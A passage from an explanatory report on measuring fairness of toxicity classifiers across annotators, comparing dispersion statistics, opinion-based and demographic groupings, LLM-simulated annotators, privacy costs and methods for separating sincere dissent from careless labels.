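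Individual labels alone changed almost nothing, as expected of a classifier that cannot tell users apart. Adding demographics to individual labels raised accuracy on toxic labels by about two percentage points and lowered it on non-toxic labels by about the same amount. Overall accuracy averages the two, so it barely moved. F1 rose by less than one point because the extra correct flags came with extra false ones. The four versions therefore behaved differently despite their nearly equal accuracies. This table doesn't separate users, so it cannot show on its own whether adding demographics made accuracy more equal across them.

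Overall accuracy can also change very little when an improvement affects few people. According to the thesis, accuracy for annotators with an ADR between 0.30 and 0.40 rose from about 0.59 to 0.64 when the classifier took account of demographics. These annotators made up 0.38% of the users, so if each labelled as many comments as other users did, a five-point gain for them would raise overall accuracy by only 0.02 percentage points.

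Overall accuracy can stay the same while mean performance across groups falls. Balayn tuned one classifier for accuracy, then again for a combination of general performance and low dispersion, weighted 3/5 and 2/5 after putting the two on a common scale. Overall accuracy was 77.1% both times. Dispersion across ADR groups fell from 0.074 to 0.061, but mean performance across the same groups also fell, from 0.61 to 0.57. The weights reflect a judgement about how much accuracy is worth giving up for equality, and Balayn chose them because they avoided settings that were very equal but very inaccurate.

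### Grouping comments and labels instead of people

Balayn proposed two further groupings to help explain why a classifier performs unequally across users. One groups comments by ambiguity, measured as the share of annotators who chose the most common label. If seven of ten annotators find a comment toxic, its score is 0.7. The name "ambiguity score" is misleading, because a higher score means more agreement.

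The other grouping sorts individual labels by popularity, which is the share of the comment's labels that match a given label. On the comment with a 7–3 split, each "toxic" label has a popularity of 0.7 and each "non-toxic" label 0.3. A classifier that outputs "toxic" is 70% accurate on the comment overall, but 100% accurate on the popular labels and 0% on the unpopular ones.

The thesis reports results for all three groupings, using two classifiers trained on data with equal numbers of popular and unpopular labels. The results below are converted from 1 minus the standard deviation to dispersion.

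| Grouping | Dispersion, majority votes | Dispersion, individual labels and demographics | Mean, majority votes | Mean, individual labels and demographics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators by ADR | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Comments by ambiguity | 0.148 | 0.099 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Labels by popularity | 0.209 | 0.138 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

Dispersion is greatest between labels and smallest between people. Even a frequent dissenter agrees with the majority on most comments, so the accuracy computed for each person covers both popular and unpopular labels.

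Only the grouping by ADR measures inequality between users. The companion groupings can show that a classifier ignores unpopular labels, but not whether the same people keep giving them. Suppose ten annotators label every item, each is the lone dissenter on a tenth of the items, and a classifier always predicts the majority label. The classifier matches every popular label and no unpopular one, so the accuracy gap between popular and unpopular labels is as large as possible. But every annotator has an ADR of 0.10 and an accuracy of 0.90, so dispersion across users is 0.

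In the ADR row, the classifier with demographic information again performed more equally across users than the one trained on majority votes, but this time its mean performance was seven points lower. Whether dispersion can be reduced without lowering the mean, as in the 2019 test, therefore depends on how the developer trains and tests the classifiers.

### The ends of the scale

A dispersion of 0 means that every group gets the same performance. With two groups, the dispersion is largest when one has an accuracy of 0 and the other has an accuracy of 1. The mean is then 0.5 and each group lies 0.5 away from it, so the sample standard deviation, which divides by G − 1, is √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.71. The population standard deviation, which divides by G, is 0.5. Balayn states in the thesis that the standard deviation is 1 in this case, but that is the range. With more groups, the maximum sample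 standard deviation falls towards 0.5. It is 0.55 for five groups and 0.53 for ten.

Published scores also differ in whether 0 or 1 is the fairest result. Balayn worried that readers would find it confusing for 0 to be the fairest, so she reported 1 minus the standard deviation, although her formal definition still uses the standard deviation. Balayn and colleagues report 0.07 and 0.04 for their two classifiers, while *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference*, which used five ADR groups, reports 0.93 and 0.96. Its table gives a hypothetical perfect classifier a score of 0, but the paper's formula gives 1. Under that formula, a score of 0 would require a standard deviation of 1, which is impossible. The 0 is probably left over from the other convention.

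Subtracting the dispersion from 1 also makes unequal classifiers look better than they are, because with five groups the score cannot fall below 0.45. A score of 0.93 corresponds to a dispersion of 0.07, which is about 13% of the maximum.

Even that maximum is a poor benchmark, since no plausible toxicity classifier is always right for some groups and always wrong for others. It would be more useful to compare the classifier's dispersion with the dispersion that the majority vote would produce for the same groups. A tester could calculate the latter from the ADRs alone, using the identity A_u = 1 − ADR_u. The tester would still need to compare the means, because a classifier that predicts the majority badly can have lower dispersion than the majority vote without helping dissenters.

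### Range, worst-served group and regression

The choice of statistic can change which classifier looks fairest. The table compares four hypothetical classifiers, each tested on the same three groups.

| Classifier | Group accuracies | Mean | Standard deviation | Range | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
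| R | 0.90, 0.90, 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| S | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

R is at least as good as P for every group and better for one, yet its standard deviation is higher. A developer who minimised standard deviation alone would reject this improvement, which harms nobody, and choose Q, the least accurate of the four classifiers. On the accuracy of the worst-served group, Q gains no advantage from being worse for other groups, and S scores highest because it is the only classifier that helps the people whom the others serve worst. However, P and Q score the same on this measure, although P is much better for two groups.

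The standard deviation can also make one poorly served group harder to notice as the number of groups grows. If two groups have an accuracy of 0.90 and a third has 0.60, the standard deviation is 0.17. With nine groups at 0.90 and one at 0.60, it is 0.09, although the range is still 0.30. Balayn's preference for the standard deviation makes sense if an outlying average is likely to be an error, but a forum that wants to know whether its classifier performs badly for any group should also report the lowest group accuracy.

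Researchers who measure inequality between demographic groups face the same choice of statistic. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) lists the statistics that papers and software use. These include the range, the largest distance from the mean, the average distance from the mean, the ratio of the highest to the lowest value, and the generalised entropy index, which economists use to measure inequality. Microsoft's Fairlearn toolkit offers the range and the ratio. The ratio depends heavily on whether a tester counts successes or failures. Accuracies of 0.90 and 0.60 differ by a factor of 1.5, while the corresponding error rates, 0.10 and 0.40, differ by a factor of 4. Lum and colleagues show that all of these statistics tend to exaggerate inequality when groups are small.

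Lum and colleagues also considered the variance, the square of the standard deviation, and wrote that they had found no one using it to summarise such inequality. But *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning* (2019) had already used it in a closely related setting. In federated learning, many devices such as phones train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. The paper defines one model as fairer than another if its accuracy is more uniform across the devices, and mainly uses variance to measure uniformity. Each device has its own accuracy, so the calculation needs no ADR groups. The paper also notes a tension between uniform accuracy and high average accuracy, so the problem of weighing the two is not limited to subjective tasks.

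Instead of comparing groups, a tester can use regression to fit a line relating each user's error to their rate of disagreement. For the six annotators in the first example, error rises by about 0.95 points for every extra point of ADR, close to the one-for-one increase that a majority-vote classifier would produce. Unlike the standard deviation, the slope shows whether error rises or falls with disagreement. If the accuracies in the example were reversed, so that the strongest dissenters got the best results, the standard deviation would still be 0.15 but the slope would be negative.

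Lowmanstone and colleagues used regression to test whether prediction error rises with an annotator's disagreement, pooling results from 46 datasets. They calculated disagreement from the training labels and error from separate test labels. They gave more weight to annotators with more test labels and adjusted for how many items each person had labelled, which is hard to do with a group average. But a straight-line fit can miss an inequality that doesn't grow steadily with disagreement. For example, if three evenly spaced ADR groups have accuracies of 0.90, 0.60 and 0.90, the slope across the groups is zero, while the dispersion is 0.17.

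## Opinion groups compared with protected attributes

A tester who compares a classifier's accuracy across groups of users must first decide how to group them. Groups based on average disagreement rate (ADR) contain people who dissent from the majority about equally often, regardless of age or gender, while groups based on a protected attribute contain people who share a trait but may disagree about the comments. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* applied both groupings to the same two toxicity classifiers, and the one that looked fairer when users were grouped by ADR looked much less fair when they were grouped by protected attribute.

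### Two groupings, opposite rankings

The majority-trained classifier learned from majority votes, and the demographic classifier learned from individual labels and each annotator's age, gender and education. The equality score in the table is 1 minus the dispersion, so a higher score means more equal accuracy.

| Users grouped by | Equality score, majority-trained | Equality score, demographic | Mean accuracy, majority-trained | Mean accuracy, demographic |
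|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Protected attributes | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The demographic classifier performed slightly more equally across ADR groups than the other classifier, but much less equally across demographic groups, where its dispersion was 0.28 compared with 0.06. A developer who measured only one kind of inequality would have chosen the classifier that did worse on the other kind.

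The majority-trained classifier was almost equally accurate across demographic groups because it gave everyone the same output and the groups dissented at similar rates. The accuracy of such a classifier for a given user depends mainly on how often that user dissents. If younger and older annotators have the same average ADR, their average accuracy will be about the same, even if some people in each age group get very poor results.

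The demographic classifier could tell the groups apart, and it was more accurate for those with more training data. The dataset has 1,862 annotators between 18 and 30 but only 30 over 60. In a logistic regression, a trait entered as a separate input adds a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the comment. The classifier can therefore learn that one age group flags comments more readily than another, but not that the two groups object to different comments. It has many labels for estimating this amount for young annotators but few for those over 60, and a bad estimate affects its output for everyone in the group. Mean accuracy across demographic groups also fell, because poor results for the 30 oldest annotators count as much as good results for the 1,862 young ones.

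The figure of 0.28 is uncertain because the paper states that its results for the rarest groups are not statistically sound, and because Lum and colleagues warn that small groups exaggerate inequality. But the majority-trained classifier had a dispersion of only 0.06 with the same small groups, so a shortage of test labels probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

The reversal can happen, for example, in a hypothetical forum with 90 younger and 10 older readers, where one reader in five in each age group often dissents. One classifier always outputs the majority vote. The other uses the reader's age but has learned mostly from younger people.

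| Readers | Number | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, age-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, rarely dissent | 72 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Younger, often dissent | 18 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Older, rarely dissent | 8 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Older, often dissent | 2 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The majority vote has an accuracy of 0.95 for readers who agree with the majority and 0.65 for those who dissent, a gap of 30 percentage points. The age-aware classifier narrows this gap to 9 points, with average accuracies of about 0.83 and 0.74. But it creates a gap between age groups. The majority vote has an accuracy of 0.89 for both younger and older readers, while the age-aware classifier has 0.83 for younger readers and 0.60 for older ones. Older readers make up a tenth of each opinion group, so their low accuracy barely affects its average.

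### Equal dissent, different opinions

Demographic groups can dissent equally often and still disagree about what is toxic. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Thekinen and colleagues, 2021) compared annotator groups in the same Wikipedia data, using only comments that both groups had labelled.

| Trait | Share of labels that were "toxic" |
|---|---|
| Gender | men 12.1%, women 16.4% |
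| Age | under 30 12.5%, over 30 15.1% |
| Education | below a bachelor's degree 15.2%, bachelor's or above 12.6% |
| First language | English 16.9%, other 11.8% |

These differences can exist even when ADRs are similar. Suppose women and men each dissent on 10% of comments, but women mostly dissent by flagging comments that the majority accepts, and men by accepting comments that the majority flags. A classifier that returns the majority vote is 90% accurate for both groups. But most of its errors for women are showing them comments they find toxic, while most of its errors for men are hiding comments they would have accepted.

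Liu and colleagues also measured each annotator's true positive and true negative rates against the majority vote. In the toxicity data, both rates differed significantly by gender and age, but neither did by education. Dissent was therefore not perfectly even across demographic groups, though it was even enough for the majority-trained classifier to score 0.94.

Two groups can label the same share of comments toxic but disagree about which ones are. Suppose women find one comment toxic and a second harmless, while men think the opposite. Both groups then label half of the comments toxic. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, warn against pooling ratings across comments for this reason. Per-user accuracy avoids the problem because it compares the classifier's output with the user's label on each comment. A classifier that flagged only the first comment would be 100%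 accurate for the women and 0% accurate for the men.

### Classifiers trained on men's and women's labels

Before Balayn and her co-authors defined their measure, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) used the Wikipedia data in *Like trainer, like bot?* to study whether a classifier reflects the norms of the people who labelled its training data. They compared male and female annotators, mainly because balanced samples of the two were easy to draw. Of the annotators, 55.6% were men and 28.6% were women, and the rest gave another answer or none.

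For each comment that both men and women had rated, Binns and colleagues drew ten ratings at random from one gender, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They built ten training sets from men's ratings, ten from women's and ten from a balanced mix. They then trained a logistic regression classifier on each of the 30 sets and tested all the classifiers on new comments with men's, women's and mixed labels. The table shows the average true positive rates on men's and women's labels.

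| Training labels | Tested on women's labels | Tested on men's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Men's | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Women's | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Both kinds of classifier did worse on women's labels, by four percentage points. Training on women's labels instead of men's raised the true positive rate by only one point for both genders. The classifiers trained on mixed labels had the highest true positive rates on all three test sets. If a classifier performs badly for one group, training it on that group's labels may therefore do little to help.

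The classifiers had a lower true positive rate for women's judgements than for men's, which means they missed more of the comments that women found toxic. They missed 57% to 58% of the comments that women collectively found toxic, compared with 53% to 54% for men. True negative rates were roughly 96% to 98% for both genders, so the classifiers wrongly flagged about the same share of non-toxic comments. The paper calls the classifiers unfair to women because they make "more false positives" when predicting women's judgements, but these figures show more false negatives. On these results, a forum that used such a filter would leave up a larger share of the comments that women find toxic than of those that men find toxic.

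Binns and colleagues also seem to have reversed the direction of women's ratings. Women's average score was 0.043 lower than men's, and they concluded that women found the comments less toxic, but a lower score on the dataset's scale means more toxic. In *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection*, Excell and Al Moubayed (2021) found a similar difference of 0.048 and concluded that women found the comments more toxic. They also report that women labelled 1.72% more comments toxic than men did. Liu and colleagues found a larger gap in the same direction.

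The gap in missed comments appeared again when Excell and Al Moubayed used BERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of text. Their model trained on men's labels caught 84% of the comments that men found toxic and 77% of those that women found toxic. Training on women's labels raised these rates to 85% and 80%. The rates are much higher than in the 2017 experiment partly because half the comments in the new test were toxic, and many were very toxic.

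A possible explanation is that women's labels are harder to predict because women agreed less with one another. Binns and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.47 among women and 0.49 among men. Comments also had fewer women than men rating them, so ten draws from the women's ratings would often have repeated the same two or three people. An average based on so few people would be noisier and harder for any classifier to match.

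An experiment with equal numbers of annotators gives some support to this second explanation. In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) used Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks, keeping only those with at least six annotators from each group they compared. They found no significant difference between classifiers trained on men's labels and those trained on women's, and the classifiers did about as well on women's labels as on men's, with F1 scores between 0.85 and 0.86. However, women agreed with each other less than men did in this data too, and Al Kuwatly and colleagues attribute the contrast with the 2017 result to the different task. They also found significant differences by first language, age and education.

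These experiments compare a classifier with the combined judgement of each gender. The women's average hides the view of a woman who disagrees with most other women, as a majority vote would. Binns and colleagues caution that gender "will rarely be the prime grouping of interest". A platform might care more about whether its classifier flags liberal comments more often than conservative ones. The researchers suggest clustering users by behaviour to find groups with conflicting views of offence.

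### Predicting one person from their traits

If people with the same traits judged comments alike, demographic groups would also be opinion groups, and a tester would not have to choose between them. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023), Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues tested how much knowing an annotator's traits helps to predict their labels. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member. Even if women flag more comments than men on average, a particular woman may flag very few.

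They used 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 annotators. Their baseline was a neural network with a shared part that processed the comment and a separate final layer for each annotator, which learned from that person's labels. They then added a layer for each demographic group, so that people of the same gender, for example, shared part of the calculation. As a control, they kept the extra layers but assigned annotators to groups at random.

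The real groups did no better than the random ones. For women, the F1 score averaged over the two categories was 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with gender layers and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6, in the same order. None of the differences was statistically significant for gender, age, education or sexual orientation. But the baseline already had examples of each person's judgements, so the experiment shows that traits add little to those examples, not how much they would help predict the judgements of someone whose labels are unknown.

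*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) uses 147,297 annotations from 2,614 people. The five annotation tasks were to judge how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The researchers trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict each person's rating from the text alone, from the text and the person's age, gender, race and education, or from the text and a number identifying the person.

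Traits improved the predictions when the same annotators appeared in training and testing. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding traits to it made no substantial difference. Traits gave almost no advantage over the text alone when the test contained only new annotators, so the model had apparently learned very little about how traits relate to judgements in general.

The traits appeared to help mainly with annotators whose combination of the four was unique in the test set. The combination identified each of these annotators, so the model could connect it with that person's earlier labels. The traits brought no consistent gain for annotators with common combinations. A classifier given demographic information can therefore become more accurate for some individuals without learning anything about their groups. This is less likely in the 2019 toxicity test, because a plain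 logistic regression adds up the effects of separate traits and cannot recognise a particular combination.

Demographic traits may predict judgements poorly because opinions about the particular comment matter more. *Who and What?* (2026) split its data into three parts and looked for annotator characteristics that affected toxicity ratings in all of them. The only two were whether the annotator was fine with seeing the comment and whether they thought it should be removed, neither of which is a demographic trait. The result is not very surprising, since both questions come close to asking whether the comment is toxic, but it supports grouping people by how they judge comments.

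### Why groups can differ when traits predict little

Other studies find clear differences between demographic groups. In *Whose Preferences?*, Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues (2024) showed 1,000 people pairs of comments that differed only in the group they mentioned, such as a religion or a gender, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one but not the other. Answers differed significantly by age, politics and education, but not between men and women. For example, people with a high-school education had 0.79 times the odds of accepting unequal treatment compared with people who had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers chose pairs because they divided people, so differences may be smaller for ordinary comments.

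Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos studied comments whose ratings cluster around separate points on the scale, which they call polarisation. They tested whether dividing annotators by a trait accounts for more of this split than dividing them at random into groups of the same sizes. Dividing by gender or race consistently did so across four datasets. Differences were also larger between groups that were further apart, such as irreligious and very religious annotators. But in the two datasets with about five or six annotators per comment, some comments remained polarised no matter how the researchers divided the annotators. They estimate that reliably attributing polarisation to a trait takes no more than 20 annotators per comment, about twice as many as the Wikipedia data provides.

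These findings are consistent with the work on individuals, because groups can differ a lot on average even when membership does little to predict a person's judgments. In Liu and colleagues' figures, women used the label "toxic" 36% more often than men. But with equal numbers of labels from men and women, gender would account for only about 0.4% of the variance in whether a label is "toxic". Most of the rest comes from differences between comments and between people of the same gender.

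*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured only how labels vary on the same text, which removed the differences between comments. Across three datasets, no single trait explained more than 6.2% of that variation, and in two of the datasets none explained more than 2.6%. Two annotators from the same demographic group agreed about as often as two from different groups. Overall agreement was 63% to 71%, and the two kinds of pairs differed by at most 3.1 percentage points.

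They explain the contrast between individuals and groups by dividing a label into three parts: how people in general judge the text, how the annotator's traits shift that judgement, and a remainder particular to the annotator. Traits can help a model estimate the shift but not the remainder. If the remainder has variance σ² and is independent between people, the expected squared error in predicting the average label of n people is

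expected error = model error + σ² / n

Suppose σ² is 0.20 and knowing people's traits reduces the model error from 0.03 to 0.02. For one person, the total error falls from 0.23 to 0.22, a reduction of about 4%. For the average of 20 people, it falls from 0.04 to 0.03, a reduction of 25%. The traits reduce the error by 0.01 in both cases, but the percentage is larger for the average because averaging removes most of the individual variation.

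The formula also shows why demographic comparisons can be useful even when traits predict individuals badly. By averaging over many people, a forum can find that its classifier misses more of what women find toxic than of what men find toxic, even if it can't predict which comments any one woman would flag.

### Language models that imitate demographic groups

Recruiting enough annotators from every demographic group is expensive, so researchers have asked language models to label texts as a member of a given group would. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (Giorgi, Cima and colleagues, 2025) compares such labels with those of real people. Its dataset contains 135,556 hate speech labels from 8,472 annotators and records the traits of the annotators and of the people the posts attack.

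For each combination of an annotator trait and a target trait, the researchers compared annotators who had the trait with those who did not. For example, they tested whether older annotators label posts about immigrants differently. Labels differed by a statistically significant amount in 900 of 1,950 combinations (46%). Teenagers and young adults tended to see less hate than others, while middle-aged and older annotators saw more, which fits the age difference in the Wikipedia data. With so many labels, even small differences can be statistically significant. Agreement was moderate to strong in most of these combinations, and the disagreements usually leaned only mildly in one direction.

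Giorgi and colleagues then gave the language model Solar the exact traits of each annotator and had it label the same posts. The model's labels differed significantly in only 65 combinations, or 3.3%. In the 36 combinations where both people and the model showed a difference, the direction and strength of the human differences were essentially unrelated to those of the model's, with a correlation of −0.1. Three other models gave similar results. All four were small by current standards, with at most about 11 billion parameters (adjustable weights).

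Larger models also predict an individual's judgments little better when given that person's traits. Wang and colleagues prompted nine models with up to 122 billion parameters to predict how particular annotators would judge offensiveness. When the prompts included traits and asked the models to reason about them, average accuracy for individuals, with offensive and inoffensive texts weighted equally, rose only from 58.7% to 58.8%. Accuracy in predicting whether annotators as a whole would find a text offensive rose from 67.3% to 69.0%, which is consistent with the averaging argument.

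A tester can't safely fill gaps in a dataset with simulated readers. If a language model gives nearly the same labels whether it plays a young man or an old woman, any classifier will seem almost equally accurate for both, and the measured dispersion will be low even if real young men and old women get very different results.

### What each grouping misses

Comparisons between demographic groups miss dissent within each group. In the hypothetical forum, the majority vote was 89% accurate for both younger and older readers, but only 65% accurate for a fifth of each age group. A comparison by age would not reveal those readers. Collecting data on more traits would help only if dissenters had some trait in common, and the evidence on individual prediction suggests that they often don't. Demographic comparisons are also limited to recorded traits. The Wikipedia data has no information on ethnicity,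 for instance, although Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that race helps explain disagreement in other datasets.

Comparing accuracy across ADR groups can miss a classifier's failure on a whole demographic group. The 30 annotators over 60 make up 0.8% of the 3,591 for whom the Wikipedia data has background information. If these 30 were spread evenly over the ADR groups and a classifier that is otherwise 68% accurate got all their labels wrong, accuracy in each ADR group would fall by only about half a percentage point. The dispersion would hardly change, so the measure would barely reflect the failure. If the law protects the trait that defines the neglected group, the forum may also face a legal problem that its fairness test gave it no reason to expect.

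Neither grouping is reliable for people who belong to a small intersection of groups. The Wikipedia data has two main genders, five age bands and seven levels of education, which make 70 combinations. Fourteen of these are for people over 60, so the 30 annotators in that age band would average about two per combination, too few to reveal much about a classifier's accuracy for others like them.

Agis Lerner and colleagues measured classifier performance for such intersections. They divided annotators by gender, race, age and politics into 24 groups of 5 to 377 people, and trained a classifier on everyone's labels. Because of the data available, the labels recorded what annotators thought the average American would consider fair, not their own opinions. The classifier generally performed better for larger groups. For the smallest group, non-white Republican women aged 38 or over, balanced accuracy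 (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) was 44.7%, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

They then trained a separate classifier for each broad demographic group and gave each classifier one vote, however many people had labelled its training data. This ensemble was significantly better than the single classifier for 9 of the 24 intersections and significantly worse for none. Balanced accuracy for the smallest group rose to 54.8%, but this figure is very uncertain because it is based on five people. Larger groups still tended to get better results.

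Training on a group's own labels did not reliably help that group here either. A classifier trained on white annotators' labels predicted non-white annotators' labels with a balanced accuracy of 58.4%, compared with 55.6% for one trained on non-white annotators' labels. The size of the training sets and the amount of disagreement within each group may both have contributed. A developer whose classifier performs badly for a demographic group should therefore test whether more labels from that group are enough to fix the problem.

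Reporting both groupings makes it harder to hide that improving one score worsened the other. If the 2019 test had used only ADR groups, the demographic classifier would have looked like a clear improvement, because it reduced the dispersion without lowering the mean. With enough annotators, a tester can also compare ADR groups within each demographic group, as in the table for the hypothetical forum. This shows whether a classifier performs poorly for older dissenters in particular or for older readers in general, which the two separate comparisons can't show.

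### The privacy cost of collecting traits

Comparing demographic groups requires personal information, which *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* acknowledges may be a privacy problem in some applications. Removing names may not be enough, because Orlikowski and colleagues found that age, gender, race and education together could single out individual annotators in their data. Someone who knew those four facts about an acquaintance, and knew that the acquaintance had taken part, might be able to find every label that person gave. In a toxicity dataset, the labels could reveal what the person thinks of comments about religion, race or sexuality.

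Broader categories reduce the risk but also hide small groups. Al Kuwatly and colleagues, for example, divided annotators only into those under and over 30 because the original age bands were very unequal in size. A classifier that failed everyone over 60 could still look adequate, because people in their thirties and forties would make up most of the older group.

ADR requires no demographic information, so a tester can include people who decline to give any. In the Wikipedia data, that would add 710 annotators. But calculating ADR requires a record of which labels came from the same person. That record may be sensitive because it lists each person's opinions, although their ADR alone reveals little. A forum could limit this risk by publishing the accuracy and size of each group and keeping the individual labels private.

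The effect on privacy also depends on whether the forum uses demographic traits to test a classifier or to run it. A test can compare groups using a sample of volunteers who give their age, gender or ethnicity, as long as enough people in each group take part, and the forum can delete their answers afterwards. A classifier that takes demographics as input, like the one in the 2019 test, needs that information about every reader for as long as the forum uses the classifier.

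## Telling a different opinion from a careless label

Comparing accuracy across users, however a tester groups them, assumes that each label records what the annotator thought of the comment, but some labels do not. *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* lists three kinds of annotators whose labels differ from the majority vote: spammers who click without reading, people who occasionally make mistakes, and people who interpret the comment differently. All of them can have a high average disagreement rate (ADR), but a classifier that contradicts a label contradicts the annotator's opinion only if the label expressed one.

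Spammers can raise or lower the measured bias. Suppose the majority labels 10 of 100 comments toxic. A spammer who clicks at random has an ADR of about 0.50, which puts them among the strongest dissenters. No classifier can be expected to match more than half of their labels, so the measured inequality rises even though they have no opinion for the classifier to ignore. A spammer who always clicks "non-toxic" has an ADR of only 0.10, so they look like a reader whom the majority vote serves well.

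### Filtering annotators by agreement

CrowdFlower had screened the annotators of the Wikipedia data with ten test questions and checks for consistency. Some spammers still got through, so Balayn applied CrowdTruth, a set of quality scores that don't require a correct answer for each comment.

CrowdTruth scores the comments, the labels and the annotators together. A comment's score is the average similarity between the labels it received. A label's score is the probability that when one annotator chooses it, another does too. An annotator's score is their agreement with each person who labelled the same comments, multiplied by their agreement with everyone else's combined labels. The scores are also used to weight one another, so disagreeing with others lowers an annotator's score less when the comment is one that everyone disagrees about than when it is clear.

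Annotators who disagree with the majority still get a lower score. CrowdTruth measures an annotator's agreement with the others by cosine similarity, which in this case is a / √(a² + b²), where a is the number of other annotators who chose the same label and b is the number who did not. If seven annotators label a comment "toxic" and three label it "non-toxic", each of the seven gets 0.89 and each of the three gets 0.27, before weighting.

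To test the scores, Balayn read the labels of a few dozen annotators with very high or very low scores and estimated what share of each person's labels were correct. When she reduced the ratings to "toxic" and "non-toxic", the mean squared difference between her estimates and the CrowdTruth scores was 0.01, compared with 0.31 for the original five ratings. She also marked 100 comments as clear or ambiguous, and CrowdTruth scored a clear comment above an ambiguous one about 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the test left out annotators with middling scores, who are the hardest to judge, and relied on Balayn's own view of which labels were correct.

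She then looked for a cut-off. Annotators who scored below 0.5 seemed to click at random or always choose the same label, even on comments that were plainly harmless or plainly toxic. She removed these annotators, about 50 of the 4,301, and their roughly 18,000 labels. She kept about 100 others who scored between 0.5 and 0.65, because most of their labels looked correct, though some looked random. Among people with higher scores, she could not separate those who made occasional mistakes from those who held different opinions.

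*Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* considers the filter satisfactory for now, partly because also removing the 100 uncertain annotators did not change the distribution of ADRs. This shows that those 100 people had little effect on the distribution, but not that the other 4,150 were sincere whenever they dissented. The filter may also miss spammers who always click "non-toxic". Most comments are non-toxic, so agreeing about them keeps these spammers' scores high, and they might not appear among the lowest scorers, where Balayn looked for spammers.

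Some signs of carelessness do not depend on what other annotators think. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, collected judgements of whether chatbot conversations were safe. They flagged annotators who repeatedly gave the same answer, took an unusually short or long time, or disagreed with others abnormally often. They then inspected these annotators' answers by hand and excluded 31 people. Checking timing and repetition can identify spammers without penalising unusual opinions, but flagging people for disagreement still puts sincere dissenters under suspicion.

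Published figures conflict on how many annotators always agree with the majority after spammers are removed. The thesis and *Designing Evaluations of Machine Learning Models for Subjective Inference* both report 10.5%, which the thesis gives as around 400 people. The 2018 workshop paper that Balayn co-wrote reports 0.09%, or about four people, after removing the same number of spammers from the same data. The smaller figure may be a proportion mislabeled as a percentage, since 0.09 of the annotators would be about 380 people.

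The share of annotators who never dissent from the majority is a poor guide to how many people a classifier serves badly. Annotators gave about 370 labels each on average, so one careless label among hundreds is enough to remove someone from that share. An annotator who dissents 8% of the time but labels only 20 comments has a 19% chance of never dissenting. Balayn concluded that a highly accurate majority-vote classifier would suit at most 10% of users, but a classifier still serves a user well if they disagree with it only once in 300 comments.

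### Asking the same person twice

People who click at random often contradict themselves when they see the same comment again, while people with a firm minority opinion tend to give the same label. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) used this difference in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* to separate stable opinions from noise. They defined an annotator's primary label for an item as the one that person would give most often if they labelled it many times without remembering their earlier answers.

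Let p be the probability that a label differs from the annotator's primary label. With two categories, a person's two labels for the same item disagree when exactly one of them differs from the primary label. The rate of self-disagreement is therefore

r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

Annotators rarely label the same item more than twice, so Gordon and colleagues pooled repeated labels from items with similar levels of disagreement. Their dataset, published by Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds tools against online abuse, had 1.8 million comments and 100,696 repeated labels. In the group that included comments with 60% "toxic" labels, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p was about 0.176.

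The next step corrects the split between annotators. If a share t of them have "toxic" as their primary label, the share of "toxic" labels in the data should be

s = t(1 − p) + (1 − t)p, which gives t = (s − p) / (1 − 2p)

For a comment with six "toxic" and four "non-toxic" labels, t is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 0.352), or about 0.65, so noise had made opinion look more evenly divided than it was. If the minority's share is smaller than p, the method attributes all the minority's labels to noise and treats the comment as unanimous. It then draws new test labels from the corrected split and compares the classifier's output with each one.

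The table gives the results for a classifier that always outputs the majority vote. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a toxic item above a non-toxic one.

| Test labels | ROC AUC | Precision | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority votes | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Individual labels as given | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Estimated primary labels | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.49 |

Correcting for inconsistency recovered only a small part of the loss, so most of the disagreement in these comments seems to come from people's stable opinions. A real classifier, a neural network with a popular design, also scored much worse against the estimated primary labels than against majority votes. Its ROC AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73 and its true positive rate from 83% to 50%.

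Gordon and colleagues checked the method on 2,662 cases in which one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, and they treated that person's most frequent label as their primary one. The correction closed 27% of the gap between the measured accuracy and the accuracy on these more reliable labels, so most of the error remained.

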